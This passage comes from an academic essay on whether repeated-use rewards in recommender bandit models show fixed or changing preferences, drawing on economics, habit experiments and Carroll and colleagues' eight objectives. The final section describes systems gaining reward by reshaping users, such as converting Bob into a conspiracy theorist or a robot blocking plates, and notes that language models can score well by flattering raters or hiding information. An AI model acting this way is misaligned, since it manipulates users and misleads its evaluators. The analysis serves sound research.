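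The economist David Kreps makes a related complaint in his 2023 book *Arguing About Tastes*. According to Grüne-Yanoff's December 2025 review, *David M. Kreps, Arguing About Tastes*, Kreps rejects Becker's approach because it relies too heavily on unobservable variables. But Grüne-Yanoff finds it hard to see how Kreps's alternative differs. Kreps lets a person's utility depend on the identity they have in mind, so the same person may see overtime as loyalty to the firm when thinking as an employee and as disloyalty to the family when thinking as a parent. This is again one function with an extra input, which is no easier to observe than music capital. Grüne-Yanoff adds that if both beliefs and desires can change, infinitely many combinations of the two will fit any choice.

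A second objection is that the fixed-taste view requires people to hold a psychologically implausible number of beliefs and preferences. Its defenders can always describe the options more finely, for example by replacing "C" with "C as a newcomer" and "C after two plays", and then attribute to the person a fixed ranking of the longer list. Dietrich and List (2010) argue in *Where do preferences come from?* that this strategy, combined with the idea that all remaining changes come from learning, makes the account simpler in one way but more complex in another. Preferences stay fixed, but the person must now hold beliefs and preferences about a vastly larger set of options.

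Dietrich and List add that learning follows rules which real changes of preference can break. People can learn only about possibilities to which they already gave some probability, so they can't come to care about something that had never occurred to them. Learning also rules possibilities out one by one, which makes it a poor explanation for someone who switches back and forth between two preferences. Finally, a person whose preferences change only through learning has no reason to guard against their own future choices. Dietrich and List give the example of an alcoholic who stays out of a bar because he expects the wine to tempt him once he is inside, even though he doesn't expect to learn anything new about wine.

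The objection about finer options is weaker against the fixed-preference reading of a bandit model when a simple rule can rank every history. With two songs and 20 rounds there are 1,048,576 playlists, and a person can have a ranking of them all without a ready-made opinion about each. The satiation formula of Leqi and colleagues ranks them with three constants per song, and a simple dislike of repetition would also rank them. The objection is much stronger when the modeller needs a new distinction for every new observation.

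Dietrich and List themselves describe a way to treat preferences as fixed. The modeller's list of options can differ from the options as the person perceives them. The person may have one fixed ranking of perceived options, while the context determines which features they perceive. This version gives the same choices as their model of changing preferences. They say the two differ in their account of the person's psychology, so psychological evidence may be needed to choose between them.

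The critics have a more direct argument from heroin. If preferences are mental states, they depend on the brain, and it would be surprising if a drug that interferes with the brain's normal working left every fundamental preference intact. The same could be said of growing up or pregnancy. Economists who use "preference" only as a summary of choices will not accept this argument, because on their definition a preference is not a mental state that the drug could alter. Even if preferences are mental states, a physical effect on the brain is not enough to show that they have changed, since hearing a song twice or reading a train timetable also changes the brain. The argument works for heroin because we have independent reasons to think the drug does more than supply information, and we have no such reasons when our only evidence is a log of clicks on C and D.

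### What a sequence of preferences leaves out

If preferences do change, people who see a change coming have to decide what to do about it. Economists usually model this as a decision tree, with a set of preferences at each point where the person chooses. Peter Hammond's 1976 paper on changing tastes uses such a tree and allows any preferences at each point. Spohn, in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, argues that this kind of tree doesn't contain enough information to determine what is rational.

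He supports this with two stories that have the same decision tree. A person initially values one option at 1 and another at 0. They can protect this preference, or expose it to an even chance of reversal and then choose by whichever preference they have. In the first story, the person reads a travel brochure late in the evening and wants to book a €3,000 holiday. They can resolve to book it first thing in the morning, or sleep on it and see whether the excitement lasts. In the second, they are about to walk down a street of persistent hawkers whose goods they don't want, even at €5. They can ignore the hawkers, or listen and risk being persuaded.

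Many people would sleep on the holiday and ignore the hawkers, although the numbers are the same. Spohn thinks the model leaves out whether the person regards the later state as superior or inferior for making the decision. A night's sleep tends to improve judgement, while a sales pitch tends to cloud it. He concedes that a modeller could add details to separate these two stories, but expects that someone could then invent another pair that the richer model can't separate. Carroll and colleagues found the same difficulty in their own framework, where telling a different story about the same mathematical example can make a system's influence on the user look desirable instead of objectionable.

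Spohn's argument is a problem for both readings. On the change reading, the evening self and the morning self have different rankings, and there is no basis for deciding which to trust. The fixed-preference reading has a single ranking of everything that could happen, but a modeller who writes it down has already decided whether to trust the evening or the morning. The exception is a person who holds that ranking at both times. For example, someone might want, both in the evening and in the morning, to book only holidays that still appeal after a night's sleep. This is a stable preference about how to choose, and the modeller only has to record it.

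### When a fixed preference can be wrong

The most serious objection to the fixed-preference reading is that it has no empirical content, because a fixed function of the whole history can fit any behaviour. Stigler and Becker found the same fault in explanations that appeal to tastes.

Like the fixed reading, the change reading can fit any behavior if it allows a new taste for every occasion, so both need restrictions before evidence can count against them. Dietrich and List answer a similar worry about their own model by limiting how many features can matter at once. If at most three yes-or-no features matter, a person can sort options into at most eight grades, so someone who reliably distinguishes nine would refute the model.

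The most obvious way to restrict models of past use is to let the past matter only through a small user state. Suppose a listener rates three plays of song A in a row at 10, 8 and 7. If the rebounding-bandits formula is right and the ratings contain no noise, then b is 10, γ is 0.5 and λ is 4. The formula then predicts 6.5 for a fourth play in a row, and 9 for a play that follows one earlier play and one round of rest. A rating of 6 after the rest would refute it. A rising bandit is stricter in another way, because only the number of past plays matters. A second play of C must give 5 whether it comes a minute or a year after the first.

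These predictions also require the same function at every date, because a modeller who can choose a new γ and λ each week can fit almost anything. Stigler and Becker apply this requirement so strictly that they say, in a footnote, that stable preferences rule out discounting the future. Their reason seems to be that someone who discounts gives a year's consumption more weight as that year approaches, which looks like a change in taste. Other fixed-preference models, such as Baucells and Sarin's, allow discounting.

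Requiring a small state and a constant function makes the reward model testable, but doesn't help us choose between reading tastes as fixed and reading them as changing. If the listener rated song A at 6 after the rest, the fixed formula would fail, and so would its translation into changing tastes. Dynamic consistency is the restriction that does bear on the choice, and Rozen's model of habits satisfies it. The condition fails if a person would pay to stop their later self from abandoning the plan they originally ranked first.

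In *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) work out which choices would reveal such a failure. They start from a 1955 model by the economist Robert Strotz, in which a person has a different utility function at each date and plans around what their later selves will do. Gul and Pesendorfer ask how this person would rank menus, which are sets of options to choose from later. Their main axiom is that when two menus are combined, the result must be exactly as good to the person as at least one of the originals.

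Suppose one menu has only salad, another has only cake, and a third has both. A person with ordinary fixed tastes finds the third as good as the better of the first two. A person who wants salad now but expects to give in to cake ranks the salad menu first and finds the other two equally good, since both end in cake. The axiom allows both of these people. It excludes someone who isn't sure what they will feel like and strictly prefers to keep both options open, and someone who could resist the cake with effort and so places the combined menu strictly between the other two. Choices between menus could therefore contradict the theory of changing tastes as well. If we can also observe the later choices, Gul and Pesendorfer show that two conditions identify Strotz's model: the person maximises something at each date, and removing options they wouldn't have chosen makes no difference to their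 earlier choices.

Gul and Pesendorfer then offer a fixed-preference interpretation of the same behaviour. A consumer might put money into an account that they can't touch until later. On the changing-taste interpretation, the consumer's later self would have spent the money, so the account helps the earlier self and harms the later one. On the fixed-preference interpretation, the consumer has the same ranking in every period. They most prefer low spending with the money locked away, then high spending, and last low spending with the money within reach, because resisting the temptation is so unpleasant. The locked account therefore makes them better off in every period. Gul and Pesendorfer prefer this interpretation because it makes clear whether the consumer is better off, and they note that both interpretations are consistent with what the consumer does.

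The best and worst outcomes in this ranking contain the same consumption and differ only in what the consumer could have spent. A history preference ranks sequences of consumption, so it must rank these two outcomes equally. The locked account is therefore evidence against a fixed history preference, unless defenders of the fixed preference may count options the person never took as part of an outcome. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that preferences with a built-in cost of self-control can match any finite set of choices that Strotz's theory allows. To keep the fixed-preference reading testable, its defenders have to say in advance what counts as part of an outcome and then keep to it.

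Changing tastes can also be mistaken for fixed ones, because a person whose tastes change can still make purchases that look perfectly consistent. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, study people with changing tastes who consume a single good. They give conditions under which someone who ignores the coming changes would follow the same plan as someone who plans around them, and one unchanging utility function would represent that plan.

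### Satiation and acquired values

These arguments allow different answers for different kinds of history-dependent reward. For a case like song A, Carroll and colleagues seem right to be reluctant to call satiation a change of preference, although Spohn lists hunger and growing tired of things among the everyday facts of preference change. A small state is enough to describe the effect, and the listener needs only a dislike of too much repetition, not an implausible list of finely divided options. Spohn's question about superior and inferior states hardly arises, since neither the fresh nor the sated listener is a better judge of music.

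Satiation is a poor example of preference change as long as the fresh and the sated listener agree on the best playlist. They want different songs next, but they can still agree that ABA is best. An alcoholic's preferences about the same evening conflict, because he wants to get through it without a drink when he is sober and doesn't when he is tempted. Neither the direction of the effect nor the fact that it wears off distinguishes satiation from addiction. Stigler and Becker use "harmful" to mean only that past use lowers what later use produces, so song A counts as harmful just as heroin does. The alcoholic's craving, like satiation, may also fade once he leaves the bar.

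A single fixed ranking over histories often fails to capture acquired values. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Before this happens, Bob wants the system never to show him such content, even at times when he would have come to believe it. Afterwards, he wants the system always to show it, even at times when he would have stopped believing it. His earlier and later selves rank the same sequences in opposite orders, so a modeller can write a single ranking only by siding with one of them or compromising between them. The man who gave up his racism is similar, although most of us approve of the change. He thinks his earlier self was wrong, not merely that the two wanted different things next.

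An acquired taste such as item C could be treated as fixed or as changing. Stigler and Becker's account fits a newcomer who would like to appreciate difficult jazz but lacks the ear for it. This person has a reason to defer to their later self, much as we persist with a hard book because a friend says it gets better. The account fits badly if the newcomer finds the prospect of becoming a jazz lover unappealing. A designer can reasonably treat satiation as a fact about recent plays and keep changes of value in θ, where disagreements between a person's earlier and later selves remain visible. For a taste like C, the designer needs to know what the newcomer thinks about acquiring it, because the rewards are 2, 5 and 8 in both cases.

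## Observations that can tell the two readings apart

Researchers can ask people to rank whole sequences, let them make and revise plans, or announce a change in advance and watch whether they prepare for it. These methods can help a designer learn what a newcomer thinks about acquiring a taste for item C, which collecting more rewards won't do. They have limits, partly because a reward can change for several reasons.

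### Five explanations of a moving reward

Suppose a listener's rating of a song falls from 10 to 7 over three plays, or rises from 2 to 8. At least five explanations could account for it:

- The listener has a fixed history preference in which past plays matter.
- The listener's preference changed, so they now rank the same complete playlists in a different order.
- The listener learned something about the item, as when a newcomer discovers that C is intricate.
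- The listener has weak self-control. They keep choosing the song, although both before and after the session they would rather have chosen something else.
- The reward signal doesn't measure preference. A click may come from a misleading headline, and a rating may fall because the listener has started to use the scale more strictly.

As an example of the last problem, Curmei and colleagues discuss operant conditioning, the tendency to repeat actions that bring a reward. Research on operant conditioning describes only behaviour, so a modeller who turns this tendency into a rule about preferences adds an assumption.

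A designer could collect the missing evidence by adding these steps to an ordinary trial:

1. Record at least two signals, such as clicks and a judgement at the end of the day about whether the time was well spent.
2. Randomise the order of the items and the length of the breaks between them.
3. Before the first play, ask users to predict their later responses and to rank some complete sequences.
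4. Give a random half of the users information about the items, or about how their own responses moved in earlier sessions.
5. Let users choose a plan, then offer them a free revision partway through.
6. Tell some users about a future incentive well before it starts.
7. Repeat the ranking after the session and again after a rest. Ask a comparison group the same questions without playing them anything, to see how many rankings shift by chance.

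### Ranking the same sequences twice

In a same-sequence test, a researcher asks a person to rank the same complete sequences at two different times. Our listener would rank AAA, AAB, ABA and BBB before hearing anything and again after two plays of song A. On the fixed-preference reading, the two rankings match. If each self applies its current valuation to every play, BBB moves from last place to first. The researcher is checking for what Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

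The wording of the question can change the answer. Suppose the researcher asks, "Would you like your next three songs to be AAA or BBB?" A fresh listener with a fixed history preference chooses AAA, by 25 to 22.5. After two plays of A, three more would give only 7, 6.5 and 6.25, so the same listener now chooses BBB, by 22.5 to 19.75. The answer changes because the listener is now comparing AAAAA with AABBB, not AAA with BBB. To repeat the original question, the researcher has to ask about the whole session, including the songs already played.

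A ranking that stays the same is good evidence for a fixed preference over the sequences in the test. A ranking that changes is harder to interpret. A newcomer who ranks five plays of D above five plays of C, then reverses that order after hearing C, may have changed their preference or learned what C is like.

To find out which, the researcher can tell another group of newcomers what to expect, for instance by showing them how people with similar tastes rated C over five plays. A newcomer who believes their own rating would also rise from 2 to 8, and then ranks C first, already prefers the sequence that includes acquiring the taste. Another newcomer may believe the forecast and still not want to become a person who enjoys C. That newcomer disagrees with their later self, and more information about C's rewards won't remove the disagreement.

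### Plans and revisions

Survey rankings have no consequences for the people who give them, so researchers often prefer to observe choices. In the choice-based version of the test, the listener commits to a playlist before the session, and the service offers a free revision after the first song. To make the first choice count, the service can carry out the original plan for a few randomly chosen listeners, whatever they say later. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) used a similar method to study phone use. They gave 0.2 percent of participants what they had picked from a list of offers, so everyone had a reason to answer truthfully.

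Suppose the listener plans ABA, hears A, and keeps the plan. They apparently still rank ABA at least as high as AAA, AAB and ABB, as a fixed history preference predicts. But their preferences may have changed without affecting this comparison, or they may have foreseen a change and chosen a plan that their later self would accept. They may also not have bothered to revise the plan, which the service can make less likely by having everyone enter the second song by hand.

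Now suppose the listener switches to AAB after the first song. By their original ranking, this lowers their total from 26.5 to 25.5 in exchange for half a point more in the second round. They may have changed their mind about which playlist is best, found A better than they expected, or given in to temptation. A second session some days later helps to separate these explanations. Someone with weak self-control tends to plan ABA and break the plan again. Someone who learned something, or whose preference changed permanently, plans AAB from the start.

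The service can also offer to remove the option to revise. A listener who would pay for this expects to break the plan but doesn't want to. They may have weak self-control, or they may foresee a change of preference that they don't welcome, like an alcoholic who stays out of bars. A listener who expects to learn something would rather keep the option.

Choices cannot show how a person ranks pasts that did not happen. The eight playlists form 28 pairs. Once A has played, the listener can choose only among the four playlists that begin with A, which form six pairs, and after a second A they can choose only between AAA and AAB. A sated listener may have come to rank BBB above ABA, but no choice could reveal this because A has already played. A researcher can ask the listener, or wait until they have recovered and let them choose from all eight playlists again. But waiting wouldn't reveal how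 they ranked the playlists while sated, and in a rising bandit the effects of past plays don't wear off.

### Mispredicting one's own satiation

People can also revise their plans because they forecast badly. Projection bias is the tendency to choose as if one's future state will be more like the present one than it will be. Allcott and colleagues cite a finding that people are more likely to buy a convertible on a sunny day. In their own model, people valuing future use put weight α, between 0 and 1, on their current state and weight 1 − α on the state they will actually be in.

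Suppose our listener has the fixed preference described earlier, but with α = 0.5. While fresh, they expect the second A in a row to give 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9 and the third to give 8.5. They expect a total of 27.5 from AAA and 27 from ABA, so they plan AAA. After one play, another A would give only 8, and this lower value enters all their forecasts. They now expect 15.5 from two more plays of A and 16 from B followed by A, so they switch to ABA. The actual totals stayed the same throughout the session, at 26.5 for ABA and 25 for AAA. A researcher who saw only the plan and the revision might report a change of preference.

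Projection bias can distort the same-sequence test too, because a fresh listener overrates future plays of A and a sated listener may underrate them. This is a reason to repeat the ranking after a rest. The researcher can also show listeners their ratings from earlier sessions before they plan. If a listener then chooses ABA from the start, the earlier plan probably rested on a bad forecast.

Accurate forecasts don't rule out projection bias. Allcott and colleagues found that people could predict the effects of a habit almost exactly and still act as if they had ignored them.

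### Time limits and a bonus announced in advance

Their experiment ran from March to July 2020. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their screen time, and the analysis covers 1,933 of them. It focuses on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a total of 153 minutes a day at the start.

A randomly chosen 60 percent of participants could set daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most people who reached a limit could postpone it, in many cases only after a delay of up to 20 minutes. This comes close to the test with a plan and a revision. The limits would have cut use by an average of 53 minutes a day across all apps if people had kept to them. Use of the six apps fell by only 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, mainly because people postponed the limits. Yet 78 percent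 still had limits tight enough to matter in the last weeks of the study. If their preferences had changed for good whenever they opened Facebook, we would expect them to have removed the limits. Repeatedly making the same plan and partly breaking it looks more like weak self-control.

Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks, although about 42 percent would give up nothing. A person with one fixed preference who dislikes resisting temptation might also pay to keep the limits, as with the locked savings account in Gul and Pesendorfer's example.

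The experiment also included an announced incentive. In the model of Allcott and colleagues, use builds up a habit stock just as plays build up song A's satiation level, except that a larger stock makes further use more attractive. If half of the stock carries over each period, an extra hour of use adds half an hour to the stock in the next period and a quarter of an hour in the one after. People who know they will soon be paid to use their phones less therefore have a reason to cut down early, since a smaller stock will make the paid period easier.

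A random quarter of participants learned that they would earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use during a three-week period starting three weeks later. The effects on daily use of the six apps were as follows.

| Period | Reduction in daily use |
|---|---|
| Three weeks between the announcement and the bonus | 5 minutes |
| Three weeks with the bonus | 56 minutes |
| First three weeks after the bonus | 19 minutes |
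| Next three weeks | 12 minutes |

The reductions after the bonus ended point to a habit. But the reduction before the bonus began was only 12 percent of what the model predicts for people without projection bias. Most of it also came soon after the announcement, whereas people who were preparing should have cut down most as the bonus approached. Participants knew the effect would last, since the predictions Allcott and colleagues collected of their use after the bonus closely matched what happened. They seem to have understood the habit but not taken it into account when using their phones.

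Allcott and colleagues estimate that participants would use the six apps for 48 fewer minutes a day, a 31 percent reduction, if they had no self-control problems. The estimate assumes, among other things, that the habit stock fades at a constant rate. It also depends on treating the extra use people want in the moment, beyond what they wanted in advance, as temptation. Someone who trusted people's preferences in the moment would count that extra use as part of what they prefer. The repeated use of limits supports treating it as temptation for many participants, though not for the 42 percent who said at the start that they used their phones the right amount.

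Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) return to these results in the policy brief *Digital addiction* and add that a habit alone need not make people worse off, because it could reflect learning or an investment that benefits the user. They rely on the 2020 experiment and warn that short videos have since spread across the platforms, which may have changed how addictive those platforms are. They also cite a 2025 study in which people left Facebook or Instagram for five extra weeks and an index of their well-being rose by about 0.05 standard deviations. That study helps to judge whether minutes of use are a good reward signal, but not whether people foresee their habits.

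### Soap dispensers in West Bengal

Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2017), in *Habit Formation and Rational Addiction*, found clearer signs of preparation. They gave households in 105 villages in rural India a soap dispenser with a hidden sensor that recorded the time of each press. In some villages, they held a lottery for a monitoring service, in which a surveyor would report every two weeks on how often the household had washed. They used a lottery so that households wouldn't take the service as a sign that handwashing was especially valuable for them. Winners learned about the service 54 days ahead, and the surveyor circled the starting date on their calendar. Other households got the same service on the same day without warning, and some never got it.

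Over the 54 days, households that expected monitoring were 5.2 percentage points more likely to wash at dinnertime than households that didn't. In the last three weeks the gap was 8 points, or 39 percent, so the effect grew as the monitoring date approached. The published article, *Rational Habit Formation* (Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues, 2022), still concludes that people wash more now when they expect monitoring later.

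In other villages, households earned a ticket towards household goods for each day they used the dispenser around dinnertime. Some knew in advance that the reward would rise to three tickets, but they didn't wash more beforehand. Hussam and colleagues give three possible reasons for such a result: people may not plan around the habit, the coming change may be too small to matter, or the activity may not be habit-forming. Too small a change fits the ticket result, because tripling the reward raised washing by only 2 percentage points, or 5 once the extra tickets had arrived. It doesn't fit the phone result, because the bonus cut use by 39 percent while it was in force. The third reason doesn't fit the phone result either, because the effect outlasted the bonus. Allcott and colleagues concluded that people failed to plan around the habit, which is the one remaining explanation for the phone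 result.

Hussam and colleagues also looked for signs of learning. Households had two weeks to get used to the dispenser before they heard about the service, and those whose children's health improved most were no more likely to keep washing. The fifth explanation, a faulty signal, accounts for another pattern. Among households with tickets, washing jumped after the surveyor's early visits and then fell until the next one, although the daily ticket stayed the same. It is more plausible that the visits reminded these families to wash than that their preference for clean hands rose and fell every two weeks, as we would have to conclude if we read the sensor log as a record of preferences.

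A habit stock that simply fades does not easily explain the longer record. The American Economic Association's *Making healthy practices habitual* (2022), a summary of the published article, reports that washing in the ticket households eventually fell to the level of households that had received only the dispenser. The following winter, when respiratory infections peak, the ticket households washed nearly twice as much as the dispenser-only households. If the stock had fallen to zero, the two groups should have behaved alike. The families may have formed a habit tied to the season, or they may have learned that washing is worth the effort in winter.

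Announced incentives show whether people foresee and act on the future effects of what they do now. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1988 theory of rational addiction, the best-known fixed-preference model of habits, requires such foresight, and the households that expected monitoring seem to have had it. But people who expect their preferences to change can also prepare. Someone who hopes to become a jazz lover before a festival may start listening to C a month ahead. And a person with fixed preferences and strong projection bias wouldn't prepare at all. The two experiments are therefore better evidence about foresight than about which reading is correct.

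### Household purchases

Another approach, the revealed-preference test, uses only a household's purchases and the prices it faced. The researcher checks whether any fixed utility function, within broad limits, would make those purchases the best the household could afford. The researcher doesn't assume a particular formula for that function.

Crawford (2009), in *Habits Revealed*, applied this to 2,388 Spanish households that bought tobacco between 1985 and 1997, each of which reported its spending for up to eight quarters. In his basic habit model, the benefit from this quarter's purchases may depend on last quarter's tobacco, and the household plans with full foresight. Crawford tested each household separately, so tastes could differ freely between them. To gauge how demanding each test was, he estimated how often random purchases would fail it. Subtracting the pass rate for random purchases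 from the actual pass rate gives a measure of success that the economist Reinhard Selten proposed.

| What may affect the benefit from this quarter's purchases | Real households that pass | Random purchases that pass | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No past purchases | 4.6% | 3.1% | 1.5 |
| Tobacco in the last quarter | 24.4% | 24.6% | −0.2 |
| Tobacco in the last two quarters | 91.3% | 79.8% | 11.5 |
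| Every good in the last quarter | 98.5% | 90.9% | 7.6 |

Crawford concludes that habits make the data much easier to reconcile with theory, and the second column supports this. But it is weak evidence for fixed preferences, because a function with enough memory can fit any history. The third column shows how often random buyers pass the same test. With one quarter of memory, real smokers pass no more often than random buyers. With two quarters, they pass more often by 11.5 points, but four out of five random buyers also pass. When Crawford let preferences depend on the past two quarters of tobacco and the past quarter of everything else, all but three households passed.

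A failure isn't decisive either. Crawford used national prices and interest rates, and half of the households that failed would have passed if their own interest rate had differed from the published one by about half a percentage point or less. A household with fixed preferences but poor foresight could also fail. Crawford stresses that passing shows only that the model is compatible with the data, since other models may fit equally well.

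Later work has refined this approach and shown its limits. *I'll never forget my first cigarette* (2013) treats habits as a durable stock and finds that this predicts Spanish cigarette purchases better than a short memory does. But Crawford and Polisson (2013), in *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability*, proved that if we don't assume a formula for utility, no finite set of prices, interest rates and purchases can distinguish a model of habits from a model of anticipation, in which people enjoy looking forward to later consumption. Cosaert and Potoms (2024), in *Intertemporal Consumption with Anticipating, Remembering, and Experiencing Selves*, allow for both anticipation and memory, again with Spanish households. Blow, Browning and Crawford (2021) worked out which purchases are compatible with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a standard model of weak self-control in which people give extra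 weight to the present.

### Ratings in the laboratory

Laboratory studies measure enjoyment more directly than purchases do. ISSEP's *Bored?*, an essay on hedonic adaptation (the fading of pleasure with time and repetition), describes the usual finding that people tend to enjoy a game or video less when they replay or rewatch it. Curmei and colleagues collected several studies that used ratings on a 100-point scale.

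| What people rated | Time or exposure | Fall in rating |
|---|---|---|
| A sticker they had put on an everyday object | Three days | 4.5 points |
| Pictures from an image search | Six viewings of 10 seconds | 1.75 points with low sentimental value, 7.75 with high |
| A song | From 10 seconds in to one minute in | 15 points |
| Paintings | Three viewings of 15 seconds | About 12 points |

A fall of 15 points within a minute is surely too quick for most people's taste in music to have changed, so satiation is the more natural explanation. A researcher could check this by seeing whether the rating recovers after a break. In the comics experiment, the higher ratings for three genres in rotation fit such a recovery. But we can't tell from momentary ratings whether someone who is tired of a painting would now rank the whole visit to the gallery differently.

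Averages can also hide differences between people. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* distinguishes people whose enjoyment stays flat from those whose enjoyment falls steadily and those whose enjoyment drops early. If half of the listeners lost 30 points and the other half lost none, the average would still fall by 15. A bandit model fitted to that average would leave too little time between plays of the song for the first group and too much for the second.

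Repetition can also raise ratings, as in studies of mere exposure. The classic example in Curmei and colleagues' review comes from a 1968 course at Oregon State University, where one person attended inside a large black bag. The other students were hostile at first and friendly later. They may have grown fond of the bag through exposure alone, or they may have learned that the person inside was harmless. Much of the later research uses stimuli with little to learn about, such as Japanese characters shown to people who can't read them. Learning is then a less likely explanation, but the results are harder to apply to songs and news stories.

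### What each explanation predicts

The table below collects the predictions. It splits satiation into two rows because people who mispredict their own satiation behave differently from people who foresee it. An asterisk marks a cell that doesn't distinguish a changed preference from at least one explanation with fixed preferences.

All the cells for a rest and for an announced incentive have asterisks. A rest can still separate satiation from learning, since people seldom forget in a week what they have learned about a song. An announcement can separate satiation from habit. Someone who has been promised a free steak dinner on Friday will skip steak on Thursday, while someone who expects a reward for washing their hands next month has reason to start now. Every cell in the row for changed preference has an asterisk, so a researcher can establish such a change only by ruling out the other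 explanations or by finding that rankings of the same sequences still differ once people are rested and well informed.

| Explanation | After a rest | After new information, without further use | When the user can commit and later revise | When a future incentive is announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiation that the user foresees | Reward recovers* | No change* | Keeps the plan and won't pay to be bound to it | Saves the item for a period when use is paid* |
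| Satiation that the user mispredicts | Reward recovers* | Plans differently after seeing their own past ratings | Revises the plan* | Prepares little or not at all* |
| Changed preference | Change may last or fade* | Usually no change* | Revises and stands by the revision* | Prepares if they foresee the change* |
| Learning about the item | Effect lasts* | Response moves at once | Revises and prefers to keep the option open* | May try the item early* |
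| Weak self-control | Urge may fade and come back* | No change* | Breaks the plan, then makes the same plan again | Means to prepare but may fail* |
| Signal that doesn't measure preference | Depends on what drives the signal* | Usually no change* | Keeps the plan while the signal moves | No definite prediction* |

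## Choosing which evaluation a system should maximise

A designer who has run all these tests still has to choose what the system should maximise. Most bandit papers state the objective in a single line. Leqi and colleagues, for instance, look for the sequence of plays with the highest expected sum of rewards. Each reward is the listener's response at the time, so this is the real-time objective, one of eight candidates that Carroll and colleagues consider.

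### What the sum of rewards adds up

On the fixed-preference reading, the sum ranks playlists as the user does if the user values a session as the sum of its rounds. Ratings of single songs can't confirm this. Suppose a listener gives the usual ratings but cares three times as much about the last song as about each of the others. Their favourite playlist is then BBA, which beats ABA by 45 to 44.5. A system that maximised the plain sum would play ABA, which the listener likes slightly less, even if its reward model predicted every rating perfectly.

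On the change reading, the sum combines scores from several selves, who must share a scale. Carroll and colleagues give an example where the selves want the same thing but maximising the sum goes against it. A person initially gives 5 points when the system leaves them alone and 0 when it influences them. Influence moves them into a state where they give 25 for being left alone and 20 for being influenced. Both selves would rather be left alone. Over three rounds, leaving them alone earns 15 points, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system gains by moving the person into the state where they give higher scores.

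Bob, a potential conspiracy theorist, gives 10 points for each round in which the system leaves him alone and −100 the first time it shows him conspiracy content. Once converted, he gives 100 for each further round of it. Over two rounds, converting him totals 0 and leaving him alone totals 20. Over three rounds, the totals are 100 and 30, so the sum favours converting him. Someone who trusts the sum might reply that the numbers should reflect how much is at stake, so if conversion were really so bad, the original Bob would have reported something much lower than −100. But the converted Bob could then raise his own numbers in response, and each could keep adjusting his numbers to outweigh the other's. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

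The system may also have helped produce the responses it counts. According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), people choose content partly because of what they have already seen, so a repeated choice is not necessarily evidence of a fixed, independent preference.

### Eight objectives

The table applies all eight objectives to the two worked examples. It assumes that each self applies its current valuation to every play, as in the simplest version of the change reading. Three objectives also need an inaction baseline, which is how the user's state would have evolved if the system had done nothing. Here we can suppose that a radio would have played B, or D, in every round, leaving the user's state unchanged.

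| Objective | How to score a plan | Best for three songs | Best for five plays of C or D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Add up the rounds, each as the user judges it at that moment | ABA (26.5) | C throughout (31) |
| Final | Add up the rounds, all as the user judges them at the end | AAB or ABB (24.5) | C throughout (40) |
| Initial | Add up the rounds, all as the user judges them at the start | AAA (30) | D throughout (30) |
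| Natural shifts | Add up the rounds, each as the user would have judged it at that moment under inaction | AAA (30) | D throughout (30) |
| Constrained real-time | As for real-time, but allow only plans that leave the user's state on its natural course | BBA (25) | D throughout (30) |
| Myopic | Count only the current round, as the user judges it now | AAB | D throughout |
| Privileged | Add up the rounds, all as one chosen self judges them | AAA for the fresh self, BBB for the sated self | D for the newcomer, C for the practised self |
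| ParetoUD | Require every possible self to like the plan at least as much as inaction, then rule out plans that another such plan improves on for one self at no cost to the rest | BBB | D throughout |

The case for the real-time objective is that the person living through a moment should be the one to judge it. The case for the final objective is that people's judgements tend to improve with time, so they should judge in hindsight. But under the final objective, a system can shape the preferences by which it will be judged. In the song example, it ends the playlist with B because a rest makes the listener think better of A when looking back. With Bob, conversion scores higher even in a one-round session, because the converted Bob gives it 100 points, while the unconverted Bob would have given 10 for being left alone. Carroll and colleagues see a similar incentive in the usual training of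 language models, where people compare finished answers. A model can score well by flattering these people or hiding information from them.

Under the initial objective, a system ignores all later changes in the user, so it should have no reason to cause any, but it may have a reason to prevent them. Carroll and colleagues describe a version of the video game *Overcooked* in which a person and a robot make soup together. The person can put onions in the pot or carry finished soup to the counter, and doing either job moves their taste halfway towards it. Suppose they begin by caring only about carrying soup. Under the initial objective, the robot has a reason to stop them from ever handling an onion, in case they come to like it. The real-time objective gives the robot the opposite incentive, because each soup takes three onions and so offers more enjoyment to a person who likes adding them.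 The robot could block the plates until the person starts adding onions.

A system that follows the initial objective can also change the self it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. His initial self scores being a poet highly, so the system pushes him into that life and keeps him there, even though he then rates each day at −10.

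The natural shifts objective lets the judge develop over time, but only as they would have without the system. It doesn't help the poet, who would have kept his ambition if left alone. It can also choose a plan that suits the person the user would have become, but not the actual user. Suppose that, without the service, the newcomer would have heard C at a friend's house in the first two rounds. They would then have valued C at 2, 5, 8, 8 and 8 over the five rounds, so the best plan under this objective is DDCCC, with a score of 36. But the actual user first hears C in the third round and rates the session 6, 6, 2, 5 and 8. The total is 27, which is lower than for hearing either item throughout.

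We could instead forbid any influence on preferences and maximise the real-time total under that constraint. For a music service, this is far too strict. Any play of A causes some satiation, so the system may play A only in the last round, where the satiation can't affect a later one. The constraint would also stop a service from helping a newcomer who wants to learn to like C. Kanwal and Tran propose a looser limit on how far preferences may shift from their course under a baseline policy. If we allowed the satiation level at the start of each round to differ from the baseline by up to 0.5, the system could play ABA but not AAB. They also distinguish short-term wants from goals, identity and values, so a designer could let wants change freely while tightly limiting changes in values.

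Myopic systems optimise only for the current round, so they can't plan to change a user to get later rewards. This loses some value, as when the system plays AAB instead of ABA. Myopic systems can also still do harm, as a case involving clickbait will show.

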